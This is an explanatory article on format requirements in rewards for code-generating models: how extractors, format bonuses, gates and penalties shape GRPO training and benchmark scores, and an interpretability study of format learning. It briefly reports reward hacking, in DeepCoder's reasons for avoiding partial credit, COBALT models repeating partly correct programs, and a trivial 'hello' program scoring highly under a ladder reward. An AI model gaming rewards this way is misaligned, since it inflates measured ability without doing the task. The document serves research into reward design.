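# Format requirements in the reward for code-generating models: what they teach and what they do to measured ability

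## What is a format requirement, and how is generated code graded?

Large language models write computer programs from descriptions in ordinary English. To check whether a program works, a grading script runs it against unit tests, which feed it known inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. On a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems, developers average the results into a score and use it to compare models. During training, they turn each result into a reward, a number that the training algorithm uses to make some responses more likely and others less likely.

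A model's response seldom contains only code. It may open with reasoning, explain the solution and close with an example of its use. Before any test can run, a program called the extractor has to find the code by looking for delimiters, the characters that mark where the answer begins and ends. For code, the usual delimiter is the code fence, the three backticks that open and close a code block in Markdown. A format requirement is a rule about the shape of a response, such as "put the code in a fence" or "put the answer between these tags", that a program checks without judging whether the answer is right. Because extraction comes before testing, a response that breaks the rule can score zero even if its code is correct.

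### From prompt to test result

Early graders did not require the model to put its code in a code fence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's Codex model the start of a Python function, consisting of its name, its arguments and a comment describing what it should do, and had the model continue. Sampling stopped when the model began something new at the left margin, such as another function, a class or a print statement, and the text before that point was the answer. The grading code in OpenAI's *human-eval* still expects only the completion.

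Chat models answer a request instead of continuing a file, so prompts now tend to ask for a fence. For example, *Eval*, a set of benchmark prompts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, asks for a self-contained script "in a markdown code block". Extractors vary a good deal. In *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), the extractor takes only the fenced part of the response, and a script submits it to the official judge of LeetCode, a programming-contest site. The pipeline in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) accepts a wider range of responses. It strips out the model's reasoning, reads a fence even if the response hit the length limit before closing it, and adds the function's first line when the model wrote only the body.

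Then the code runs, normally in a sandbox to protect the rest of the machine from faulty or malicious programs. The training setup in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) runs each program in a separate process, with limits of ten seconds and 2 GB of memory. These limits stop infinite loops but leave room for a brute-force solution. The type of error helps show why a run failed. A failed assertion means that the code ran and gave a wrong result. A syntax error or an undefined name may be the model's mistake, but it may equally be the extractor's, if it picked up a line of English or missed half the program.

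Four benchmarks recur in this literature:

- HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems with 7.7 tests each on average.
- MBPP holds short, basic Python tasks, and its makers also released a hand-checked subset without the ambiguous descriptions and broken tests.
- APPS has 5,000 training and 5,000 test problems, most of which ask for a whole program that reads input and prints output.
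- LiveCodeBench collects contest problems and tags each with its release date, so that testers can choose problems newer than a model's training data.

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, started the last of these with 511 problems, and it had grown to 1,055 by April 2025.

### One function, three responses

Suppose a problem asks for a function `largest` that returns the biggest number in a list. Here are three made-up responses, each with the same correct function. The fenced response is the one the prompt asked for:

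````text
Python's built-in max does this.

```python
def largest(xs):
    return max(xs)
```
````

The unfenced response has the same words and the same code:

````text
Python's built-in max does this.

def largest(xs):
    return max(xs)
````

The two-block response shows how to call the function before defining it:

````text
You would use it like this:

```python
print(largest([3, 9, 4]))
```

The function itself:

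```python
def largest(xs):
    return max(xs)
```
````

A strict extractor reads the answer only in the required format, and a lenient one also reads it elsewhere in the response. Say that the strict extractor here takes the first fenced Python block and nothing else. A common sort of lenient extractor does the same, but if it finds no fence it searches the text for a function definition. A more careful lenient extractor looks through everything for the definition of the function the problem named. With one point for passing all tests, they award:

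| Response | Strict (first fenced block) | Lenient (first block, else search the text) | Lenient (find the named function) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unfenced | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two blocks | 0 | 0 | 1 |

People tend to overlook the zero in the middle column. The fallback runs only when the strict rule finds nothing, and in the two-block response the strict rule finds a valid line of Python that calls an undefined function and crashes. This kind of leniency therefore helps when the fences are missing, but not when the rule extracts the wrong block.

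Published extractors have the same quirks. The one in *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (2025) reads the first Python block or, if there is none, treats the entire response as code. It would miss the two-block response and probably the unfenced one too, since an English sentence is not valid Python. The study's prompts ask for exactly one block, which avoids most of these problems. The extractor in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) looks for fences, then for function definitions by their indentation. It logs which method worked so that the researchers can tell formatting failures from reasoning failures. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) scores every line as code or prose, which handles missing or nested fences.

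How much a strict format rule lowers a model's score depends on how often the model breaks it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025), the researchers asked for corrected code inside YAML, a structured text format in which indentation carries meaning. Of that code, 94.70% ran without errors, 4.08% had indentation errors and 1.08% had YAML errors. The graders marked code with either error incorrect, even where a trivial repair might have made the tests pass. The rule therefore lowered the score by at most about five points, which is smaller than many differences between models but larger than some.

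### Why have a format at all?

A Python interpreter accepts only a program, so the extractor has to separate the program from the rest of the response. The response may contain a rejected draft, a usage example and a test as well as the solution. Without a format requirement, the extractor could search the whole response, but it would have to guess which code is the solution.

In mathematics, where the answer is often a single number, a popular fallback is to guess that the last number in the response is the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that this rule fails when the model writes "42 dollars" or repeats numbers from the question, and recommends a fixed slot for the answer instead. In one case, a length limit cut the model's reasoning short, and a loose pattern then extracted something from the fragment, hiding the real answer. A strict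 extractor would have returned nothing, and the low extraction rate would have exposed the problem.

Conversely, a strict grader can be unfair to a model that knows the answer but phrases it differently. For its multiple-choice tests, *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, extracts the answer by searching for the exact phrase the prompt requested, then looser versions of it, then the last letter in parentheses, and finally the last capital letter standing alone. This method is generous, and its final step is rather speculative.

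Lenient extraction is a bit safer for code than for either of these, because stray text almost never passes a good set of unit tests, whereas a stray capital letter matches the right choice fairly often by luck. But an extractor that runs every code block it finds and rewards the model if any of them passes lets it make several attempts that are graded as one.

### From test result to reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each response and its score is the reward. *Tulu 3*, which introduced the name, used a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise, on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. For code, the checking program is the test suite. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), concludes that running the code gives the most faithful reward wherever tests exist.

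*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two usual rewards for generated code. A binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, while a pass-rate reward is the share of tests passed. Pass-rate rewards gave more varied feedback but did not reliably produce better models, so the arithmetic below uses binary rewards. Developers can also reward the format itself, separately from correctness.

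Much of the work on RLVR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage of each response:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

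If two responses in a group of eight contain correct code but only one puts it in a code fence, a strict extractor gives one reward of 1 and seven of 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation, dividing by the group size as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), is about 0.33. The fenced correct response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the update pushes the unfenced correct response down as hard as the wrong ones. If a lenient extractor reads both, the two correct responses each get +1.73 and the remaining six get −0.58. *What Broke & Why* calls each such miss in mathematics "a wrong gradient", meaning an update in the wrong direction.

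If none of the eight responses has fenced code, the strict extractor gives them all zero reward, even if the code is correct. No reward then differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the group. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* tries to avoid such groups by starting with four responses and sampling more, up to eight in total, until the rewards differ.

The extractor determines which format counts. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained small models on code and found that the one with the largest gains, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, seldom put its answers in answer tags. It reliably put its code in fenced blocks, so the code was easy to extract. A grader that required the tags would have extracted almost nothing from the same responses.

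### Splitting the score

The usual measure on code benchmarks is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it for each problem by sampling n programs, counting the c that pass, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then average over problems. With ten samples of which two pass, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

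Any score of this sort for single responses, pass@1 included, splits into two factors:

score = extraction rate × accuracy among extracted answers

The extraction rate is the share of responses in which a given extractor finds an answer. A model's score equals its extraction rate times the share of extracted answers that are correct. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) state this identity for mathematics in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, and it also holds for code. For example, if a model writes 200 programs, the extractor finds code in 100 of them (50%), and 60 of those pass (60%), the score is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

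With that 30% score, the model could be solving anywhere from 30% of the problems, if all the unread programs were wrong, to 80%, if they were all right. The true figure could be higher than 80% if the extractor sometimes took the wrong block. If training then raises the extraction rate to 90% and accuracy among extracted answers stays at 60%, the score rises to 54%, though the programs may be no better than before.

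*Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse case in code, where the model used the right format but solved almost none of the problems. During training, the reward for extractable code soon came close to 1, while the reward for passing the tests stayed near 0.

Chang and colleagues caution that the split does not identify causes. The two factors can move together. If the responses that the extractor used to miss contained weaker code, extracting them lowers the accuracy among extracted answers even though the model has not got worse. Accuracy also depends on whether responses with no readable answer are counted. In *Same Answer, New Box*, a study of multiple-choice questions, Lyu (2026) counts them as wrong, because an extractor allowed to skip questions could raise measured accuracy by skipping the hard ones.

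Sampling more programs can shrink the measured effect of format failures. Suppose 60% of a model's programs for a problem are correct, but the extractor misses half of all programs at random, so only 30% succeed. The format failures lower pass@1 by 30 points, but they lower pass@5 by only 16, from 99% to 83%.

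## How is a format requirement written into the reward?

After choosing an extractor, a developer must decide what a response earns when it breaks the format and whether it earns anything for following it. Published recipes handle this in five main ways. Some leave format out of the reward and let unreadable code score zero. Others test only well-formatted responses and give them a little credit before testing. A third group adds a format bonus to the score for correctness, and a fourth subtracts a format penalty. The fifth gives a program more credit the more stages it completes on the way to passing the tests. The same response can tie for the top score under one recipe and for the bottom score under another.

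### The silent gate

The simplest design is the binary reward with no term for format at all:

R = 1 if the extractor finds code and the code passes every test, and 0 otherwise

A format gate gives zero reward to any response that breaks the format, without running its code on the tests. The gate is silent, meaning that a correct program the extractor missed gets the same zero as a wrong program.

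DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model from Agentica and Together AI, gets a reward of 1 if its code passes all the sampled tests and 0 if it fails any, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*. *Open, Compact Code Generator* adds that the code has to pass the problem's 15 hardest tests, judged by input length, within 6 to 12 seconds. The developers avoided partial credit because it can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task any better.

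The drawback is that a zero is hard to interpret. While collecting training problems, Agentica and Together AI found that flawed or missing tests often produced null or misleading rewards too. A long run of zeros may come from bad code, failed code extraction or bad problems, and the reward alone does not show which.

The same rule is also used outside code. *GDSD* (2026), a method for training diffusion language models (which fill in masked text over many steps instead of writing strictly from left to right), applies it to small Sudoku puzzles. The extractor takes the digits inside the last pair of answer tags, and the reward is 0 if there is no valid answer. The tags are the only strict requirement, since the grader pads answers shorter than 16 digits with zeros and cuts off any extra digits.

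### The format bonus

The pairing of an accuracy reward with a format reward, which later recipes have copied widely, goes back to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

R = R_accuracy + R_format

The two terms have the same weight. For code, the accuracy reward comes from the tests. For mathematics, the model has to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box. A right number outside the box presumably earned nothing for accuracy, so the pairing has a silent gate inside it. The format reward is for something else, namely putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. DeepSeek's stated purpose was to mark off the reasoning so that people could interpret and analyse it, which has little to do with finding the answer. (The paper's introduction describes the reward as resting solely on correct final answers. The format term makes that not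 quite true.)

DeepSeek does not give the sizes of the two rewards. If each is worth 1 point, a wrong program with its tags in order earns 1 of 2 possible points.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, kept the addition but changed what the format term checks. Their recipe, for a diffusion language model, is

R = R_format + (tests passed / total tests)

where R_format is 1.0 for a valid Markdown code block containing correct Python syntax, 0.5 for a valid block with a syntax error, and 0 if there is no valid block. The tests run only when R_format is 1.0, so this is a bonus with a gate attached. *GDSD* uses the same three-step scale and the same condition for its code tasks. Neither code reward includes a check on reasoning tags.

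Half of the maximum reward is a large share for a well-formatted block of valid Python, and Swift's *Code Training with GRPO*, a guide to a widely available training library, uses a far smaller one. It weights the test-based reward 1.0 and the format reward 0.1, so format makes up about 9% of the maximum. The guide's example trains a 7-billion-parameter model on Python problems, with 14 responses to each prompt. The format function rewards formatted responses that include code blocks.

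At the other extreme is a study of Prolog, a logic programming language that is scarce in training data. Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Code*, trained small models to solve school mathematics problems by writing Prolog programs, and compared each program's result with the known answer. The format part of their reward has three pieces:

- 0.125 for each required tag (the template has tags for reasoning, code and a query), up to 0.625, with 0.5 off if the query sits inside the code block;
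- 0.5 if the response matches the template exactly;
- 0.5 if a pattern search can extract the code, even with small errors outside the tags.

A perfectly formatted response earns all three format rewards, for a total of 1.625 points. A correct result adds 1 point, so format accounts for 62% of the maximum reward.

In the rest of Pennino and colleagues' scale, a program that runs but gives the wrong result loses 1 point, one that does not compile loses 0.5, and one that times out loses 0.1. With perfect formatting, the totals are 2.625 for a correct program, 1.525 for a timeout, 1.125 for a syntax error and 0.625 for a wrong result. They explain that they penalised syntax errors more than timeouts to favour runnable code early in training. But a program that runs and gives the wrong result scores lower than one that does not compile, which seems to work against that aim.

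Giving credit for each tag also rewards partly formatted responses. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), which trains models to write solver programs, instead multiplies three yes-or-no checks, so failing any one makes the product zero. The checks are that the response has exactly one reasoning block, that it has exactly one code block, and that the two are in the right order.

### The paid gate

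*Magistral* (2025), the paper on the first reasoning models from the French company Mistral, combines a gate with a small payment for getting through it:

- R = 0 if the response breaks any format rule;
- R = 0.1 if it follows the format but fails a test;
- R = 1.0 if it follows the format and passes every test.

The response must start with the opening reasoning tag and contain exactly one pair of reasoning tags. For a coding problem, the part after the reasoning must have at least one block fenced with triple backticks and labeled with the name of the programming language. For a mathematics problem, the final answer must be in a box. If the response fails any of these conditions, grading stops.

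If a response passes the format check, the grader takes the first code block of the answer and runs it on 20 randomly chosen tests, the same 20 for every response in the group. Each test has a limit of 4 seconds and 300 MB of memory. Passing all 20 adds 0.9 to the reward.

The format check accepts any number of code blocks, but the extractor reads only the first. With the right tags, the earlier made-up response that showed how to call `largest` before defining it would pass the check and earn 0.1, then fail the tests. For mathematics, the extractor reads the last box, so intermediate results in earlier boxes do not count against the model.

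Mistral also adjusts the reward for length and language. As a response nears the length limit, a penalty grows steadily from 0 to 0.1. A wrong answer in perfect format that runs to the limit therefore gets 0, the same as one that broke the format rules. Mistral adds another 0.1 if a classifier judges that the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in one language. It introduced this bonus after early experiments produced responses that mixed English, Chinese and Russian.

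### The format penalty

In COBALT, a method for training models to repair their own code over several attempts, a format failure costs nearly as much as a correct program earns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, add three terms and limit the total to the range from −1 to 1:

R = clip(R_correct + R_improve + R_format, −1, 1)

The correctness term is 1.0 if the program passes every test, 0.2 if it passes at least half, 0 if it passes at least one but fewer than half, and −0.1 if it passes none. The researchers had tried using the pass rate directly and found that models learned to keep producing partly correct programs. The improvement term is a tenth of the change in pass rate from the best earlier attempt.

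R_format is −0.9 if the response breaks the format rules. The rules include having a single reasoning tag followed by a single complete code block, and no string of 32 or more characters may occur eight or more times. If the format is valid, R_format is a bonus of up to about 0.1 for longer reasoning and for certain keywords in it.

A correct, well-formatted program gets 1.0 from the correctness term, and its other two terms cannot be negative, so its total after clipping is always exactly 1. The bonus for long reasoning therefore changes the reward only for programs that fail at least one test.

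Chen and colleagues do not say what happens to the code in a badly formatted response. If the system still finds the code and the code passes every test, the response gets 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, plus any improvement. If the system treats the response as failing every test, the total is −1. Even in the first case, a correct program with a format error scores below a well-formatted one that passes half the tests.

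In *Afterburner*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) used a symmetrical format term to train a model that rewrites code to run faster or use less memory. The term is 1 if the response puts its thinking and its solution in the required tags and −1 if it does not. The reward is a weighted sum of this term and terms for correctness and efficiency. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 2,071 responses in the required format, selected from 3,392 responses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

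It matters little whether a developer calls the format term a bonus or a penalty. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, and a format term of 1 or −1 has exactly the same effect as one of 2 or 0. The effect depends on the gap in reward between following the format and breaking it, along with any gates or clipping. COBALT's gap is at least 0.9, while Magistral's is 0.1 for a program that fails its tests.

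### The ladder

Generated code can fail at several stages before it passes a test, starting with its format. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares rewards aimed at different stages. Its format reward can be as simple as checking whether the extracted code is empty, and its syntax reward checks whether the code parses. A third reward uses the score from Pylint, a program that analyzes Python code without running it and rates it on a scale up to 10. The study treats the format reward as a basic requirement that does not improve a model's coding by itself.

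A ladder puts such stages into one score. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, give a program the following functional reward, where k is the number of tests passed out of T:

| Highest stage reached | Functional reward |
|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 |
| Parses as Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

The total reward is 0.6 times this figure plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit, a tool that flags risky Python code.

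They argue for partial credit because models rarely passed every test. On contest-style problems, the best of three open models wrote valid Python 83.4% of the time but passed all the tests only 14.3% of the time. The weakest passed all the tests 1.3% of the time. In about 60% of the failures, the program printed the wrong output. In roughly another 25%, it printed nothing, often because it computed a value but never printed it. A binary reward gives these programs a score of zero, the same as it gives gibberish.

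The upper steps are easy to reach, though. A one-line program that ignores its input and prints "hello" scores 0.6 for function and, with a clean security scan, 0.76 in total, against 1.0 for a perfect solution. Code that does not parse can still earn 0.4 from the security term, since the pair's own small evaluation counted every program as clean even though more than half of the baseline model's programs had invalid syntax. The average rewards reported there are 0.40 or 0.41, lower than the ladder would give those models, so the evaluation probably scored function by tests passed alone.

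Sijwali and Saha state no rule about fences or tags, but their ladder punishes some format failures indirectly, because English mixed in with the code will not parse. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* has a format check and also gives 0.1 if the code runs without an error and another 0.1 if the output has the required field. It subtracts 0.2 if the code contains the words "sorted" and "weight" but not "interactions", a crude way to discourage solutions that merely sort the items.

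### What later recipes kept from DeepSeek-R1

Later rewards kept the check for reasoning tags more often than they kept the equal weights. The rewards in Magistral, COBALT, Afterburner and *Beyond Inference-Time Search* all check that the model has marked off its reasoning. Mistral and Swift cut the format term to about a tenth of the total, while Ni and colleagues kept it at half but applied it to the code block instead of the tags. DeepCoder's reward, as described, has no separate format term.

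Many recipes also made the accuracy reward depend on the format. Magistral, *GDSD* and Ni and colleagues run the tests only if the format is right, whereas DeepSeek added the two rewards, so a response without its tags could still earn the accuracy reward. When DeepSeek moved on to general requests, it kept a format reward and added it to the score of a learned model of human preferences, along with a language reward equal to the share of words in the target language.

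Some recipes instead make a secondary reward depend on correctness. The survey by Masud and colleagues describes Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only after the code has passed its tests, and the survey recommends this order for secondary goals where possible. Format rewards seldom work this way. In all the recipes above that have a separate format reward, a response can receive it even if its program fails every test.

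### Five responses under each design

Take a contest problem whose prompt asks for reasoning between tags, followed by a program in a fenced block. Five made-up responses come back:

- The unfenced response has its tags in order and a correct program, but no fence.
- The wrong response has perfect formatting and a program that runs, prints something and passes no test.
- The correct response has perfect formatting and a program that passes every test.
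- The broken response has perfect formatting and a program with a syntax error.
- The untagged response has a correct program in a proper fence but lacks the closing reasoning tag.

The scores below assume that every recipe uses the same extractor, which reads the fenced block whether or not the tags are complete. A program without a fence fails every test. DeepSeek's two rewards count 1 point each, the ladder shows only the functional reward, and the smaller terms for length, language and improvement are zero.

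| Design | Unfenced | Wrong | Correct | Broken | Untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal bonus, *DeepSeek-R1* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bonus with a gate, Ni and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Paid gate, *Magistral* | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Penalty, COBALT by Chen and colleagues | −1 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ladder, Sijwali and Saha | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

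The untagged response's rank varies the most. It ties for first under the silent gate, the gated bonus and the ladder, none of which checks the tags. Magistral's rule gives it no reward, which ranks it below a program that does not parse. Under DeepSeek's equal bonus, it ties with three responses that failed or went untested. COBALT places it above the wrong program but well below the correct one. The silent gate would also give it zero if the extractor read only what follows the closing tag.

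The unfenced response never scores higher than a fenced program that fails, but this depends on the extractor. If a lenient extractor found the code without the fence, the response's score would rise to 1 under the silent gate and the ladder, 2 under the equal bonus and 0.1 under COBALT's penalty. It would stay at 0 under Magistral's rule and that of Ni and colleagues, because both are explicit gates that check for the fence before any test runs.

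The designs also differ in how they score bad code. The gated bonus and the ladder rank the wrong program above the broken one, four of the six designs give both the same score, and the Prolog study's scale would rank the broken one higher.

### What a small weight is worth

Standard GRPO trains on advantages, not on the raw rewards in the table, so a format term's effect depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose one of eight responses is correct and well formatted, three are well formatted but wrong, and four are wrong and badly formatted. With DeepSeek's equal weights, the three well-formatted wrong responses each get an advantage of +0.54, so training makes them more likely. With Swift's weight of 0.1, they each get −0.21.

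If all eight programs fail, the weight of the format bonus doesn't matter. For example, if four responses follow the format and four do not, the first four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 1.0, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the bonus's size. On problems that are too hard for the model, a small bonus therefore has as much effect as a large one.

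Mistral's version of GRPO avoids most of this. It subtracts the group's average but rescales across a larger batch of responses, not within each group. Before rescaling, the all-failing group above has advantages of only ±0.05, compared with ±0.45 for a well-formatted group in which half the programs pass. Mistral also discards any group whose rewards are all equal, so the 0.1 for format keeps a group of failures in training as long as some of its responses follow the format and others do not.

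## How does a format requirement change what the model learns?

Under a format requirement, a model can increase its reward by writing better programs or by putting the programs it already writes where the extractor will find them. If the model often breaks the format rule at the start of training, fixing the format raises the reward more, so training tends to improve format first. This order is expected from how the reward is calculated, and the best evidence for it comes from mathematics, where researchers tracked one small model's internal changes during training. The evidence for code is more limited and covers only part of the sequence.

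### What a point of format is worth

Write q for the extraction rate and u for the accuracy among extracted answers, so that the score is q × u. If training changes both by small amounts, dq and du, the score changes by

d(score) = u dq + q du

The score is the extraction rate q times the accuracy u on extracted code, so a one-point gain in extraction rate adds u points to the score and a one-point gain in accuracy adds q points. The two gains are equal when q equals u. A model that fences its code 20% of the time and solves 60% of the problems when it does scores 12%. Ten more points of extraction rate raise its score to 18%, while ten more points of accuracy raise it only to 14%. Once the model fences 90% of its code, with accuracy still at 60%, ten more points of extraction rate add 6 points and ten more points of accuracy add 9.

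The formula gives the value of each kind of improvement but not how hard it is to achieve. Format should be easier to improve. A code fence is the same few characters on every problem, so every group that rewards it pushes the model in the same direction. Learning to solve a graph problem probably helps much less with a problem about parsing dates.

### What eight responses teach

GRPO only compares rewards within a group and never computes q or u. Suppose two responses in a group of eight have a fence and three contain correct code, but only one has both. Under a silent gate, as in the earlier example, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, including the two with correct code but no fence.

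Adding up the advantages by property shows what the group as a whole reinforces. The two fenced responses sum to +2.27 and the three correct ones to +1.89. The group therefore pushes the model harder toward the fence than toward correct code, although the one rewarded response needed both. In general, if k of N responses earn the reward, F have a fence and C are correct, the two sums are

- fence: k(1 − F/N) / standard deviation
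- correct code: k(1 − C/N) / standard deviation

Training pushes the model harder toward whichever property is rarer. As F approaches N, the push toward the fence shrinks to zero, leaving only the push toward correct code.

The model learns nothing from a group in which no response earns the reward. Li and colleagues note that hard problems produce such groups, and a strict extractor adds more. Suppose a model writes a correct program 30% of the time but fences only one response in ten, whether or not the code is right. Then 3% of its responses earn the reward, and 78% of groups of eight contain no rewarded response. If it fenced every response, only 6% would. (Real problems vary in difficulty, which raises both figures.) So a model that rarely follows the format gets few groups to learn it from, and its training can start slowly.

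### What a small payment does to a group

A separate format reward lets training start, since rewards then differ even when every program fails. In groups where every program fails, though, standard GRPO gives a small format reward the same effect as a large one. *GDPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards at once, shows that for a pair of responses, rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) analyses the division by the group's standard deviation as an adaptive step size, which grows when the rewards barely differ. This helps when the small difference reflects correctness, but if the responses differ only in a code fence, the model takes an equally large step toward using fences.

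The table shows the advantages under Magistral's payments of 0, 0.1 and 1.0, but with standard GRPO's division by the group's own spread.

| Group of eight | Fenced and correct | Fenced and wrong | Unfenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fenced, both wrong | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Two fenced, one of them correct | +2.63 | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| Eight fenced, one correct | +2.65 | −0.38 | – |
| Seven fenced, all wrong | – | +0.38 | −2.65 |

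In the top row, two wrong programs each get an advantage of +1.73 for their fences. Two correct programs in a group of failures would get the same advantage under the silent gate, so in this group a reward of 0.1 for format has as much effect as a reward of 1.0 for working code. The next row shows that the format reward matters far less once a single program passes. When all eight responses follow the format, the 0.1 cancels out and the advantages exactly match those of the silent gate.

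The bottom row shows a group after the model has learned the rule. One response breaks the format, no response passes, and the one that broke the format gets −2.65. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that a reward close to its maximum can still have a lot of influence as long as it varies within groups. A model that follows the format 96% of the time will break it at least once in 28% of groups of eight.

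A hobbyist's report suggests that the last few percentage points of format compliance may be hard to gain with a format reward. *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a laptop-scale setup. The format reward rose quickly, then accuracy started to improve, and then the format reward stalled at about 0.96, whereas supervised training on examples of the format had reached nearly 100%. The poster asked whether this happens because the format reward gives no signal once all four responses in a group comply, while the KL penalty keeps pulling the model back toward its original behavior. The stall is consistent with this theory, since at 96% compliance 85% of groups of four contain no lapse, but this is one small run. Mistral dropped the KL penalty from its version of GRPO, so its training would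 not have had this effect.

Format rewards can also make a model less likely to produce a correct program. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that adding other rewards to a correctness reward can give a correct response a negative advantage. For example, a group scored with DeepSeek's equal bonus might have three correct programs and four wrong ones in good format, plus one correct program without its reasoning tags. The untagged program and the four wrong ones each earn 1 point and get an advantage of −0.77.

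*Magistral* rescales across a minibatch of many groups instead of within each group, which shrinks the effect in the top row. If the minibatch's spread is 0.4, the two fenced wrong programs get +0.19 instead of +1.73. But this protection depends on enough programs passing elsewhere in the minibatch. If every program in the minibatch fails and a quarter of each group has a fence, the minibatch's spread is as small as the group's, and the fenced programs get +1.73 again. This could easily happen to a weak model on hard problems at the start of training.

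It is less clear whether any of this matters in practice. Mistral compared dividing by the minibatch's spread, dividing by the group's spread and not dividing, and found no significant difference in test performance or in how fast responses grew longer. This is some evidence that the choice matters little, but those two measures might not have revealed a difference in how quickly the model learned the format or how many updates it spent on it.

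### Watching the change inside a model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the format effect inside a network. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with GRPO and saved 13 checkpoints between step 0 and step 600. A response earned the reward only if the right number appeared inside answer tags or a box. The main experiments did not involve code.

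To compare checkpoints, Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a long list of features, each of which tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. The numbering of features is arbitrary, so feature 924 in one autoencoder does not correspond to feature 924 in another trained separately. They therefore trained a single autoencoder on activity pooled from the starting model and all its checkpoints, which let them measure how much more or less active each feature became.

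Training changed the model rather little. Most of the change fell on about ten of the 12,288 features, and it was concentrated near the output, with the largest shift in layer 27 of 28 more than four times the largest in layer 6. The features that grew more active responded to:

- arithmetic operators;
- the edges of blocks of mathematical notation;
- breaks between paragraphs and reasoning steps;
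- the openings of new steps.

The features that grew less active responded to the people, things and units in the problem and to connecting prose. The model had learned more than the rule required, since the reward depended only on the tags or the box, not on paragraph breaks. Du and colleagues group all the amplified features as formatting scaffolds. That label fits the features for step breaks better than those for operators, which could also reflect more calculation.

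About 86% of the total amplification had happened by step 50, the first checkpoint after the start, so it could have happened even sooner. The remaining 550 steps added the other 14%.

### Steering instead of training

Du and colleagues scored each answer with a strict extractor, as the reward did, and with a lenient one. They also recorded the tag rate, the share of responses with a valid wrapper, whether or not the answer was correct. In one of their examples, the untrained model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but left off the wrapper. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the wrapper.

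They then tested whether the amplified features caused the improvement. They added the directions of those features to the original model's internal activity while it wrote its answers, without training it. This technique is called steering. The table gives the results at the best steering strength and the results for the model after ordinary training.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
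|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Untrained, steered | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Trained | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering nearly quadrupled strict accuracy without any training, and it did slightly better than training on all three measures. Lenient accuracy rose by six points, but the 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.203 to 0.361 before, 0.255 to 0.422 after), so the model may not have solved more problems. Adding random directions did not produce the same peak, which suggests that the effect comes from these features and not from disturbance in general. Raising the strength from 10 to 20 ruined the output, and strict accuracy fell to zero.

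The researchers tried four steering strengths, so the results for the best one are slightly inflated. The test was also small, since the intervals imply about 120 answers per condition, and the untrained model's strict score rests on six correct answers among eleven wrapped ones. According to the paper's summary, steering recovers around 80% of the training gain, but in the table, strict accuracy rose more under steering than under training. These numbers support only the rougher claim that steering recovers most of the gain.

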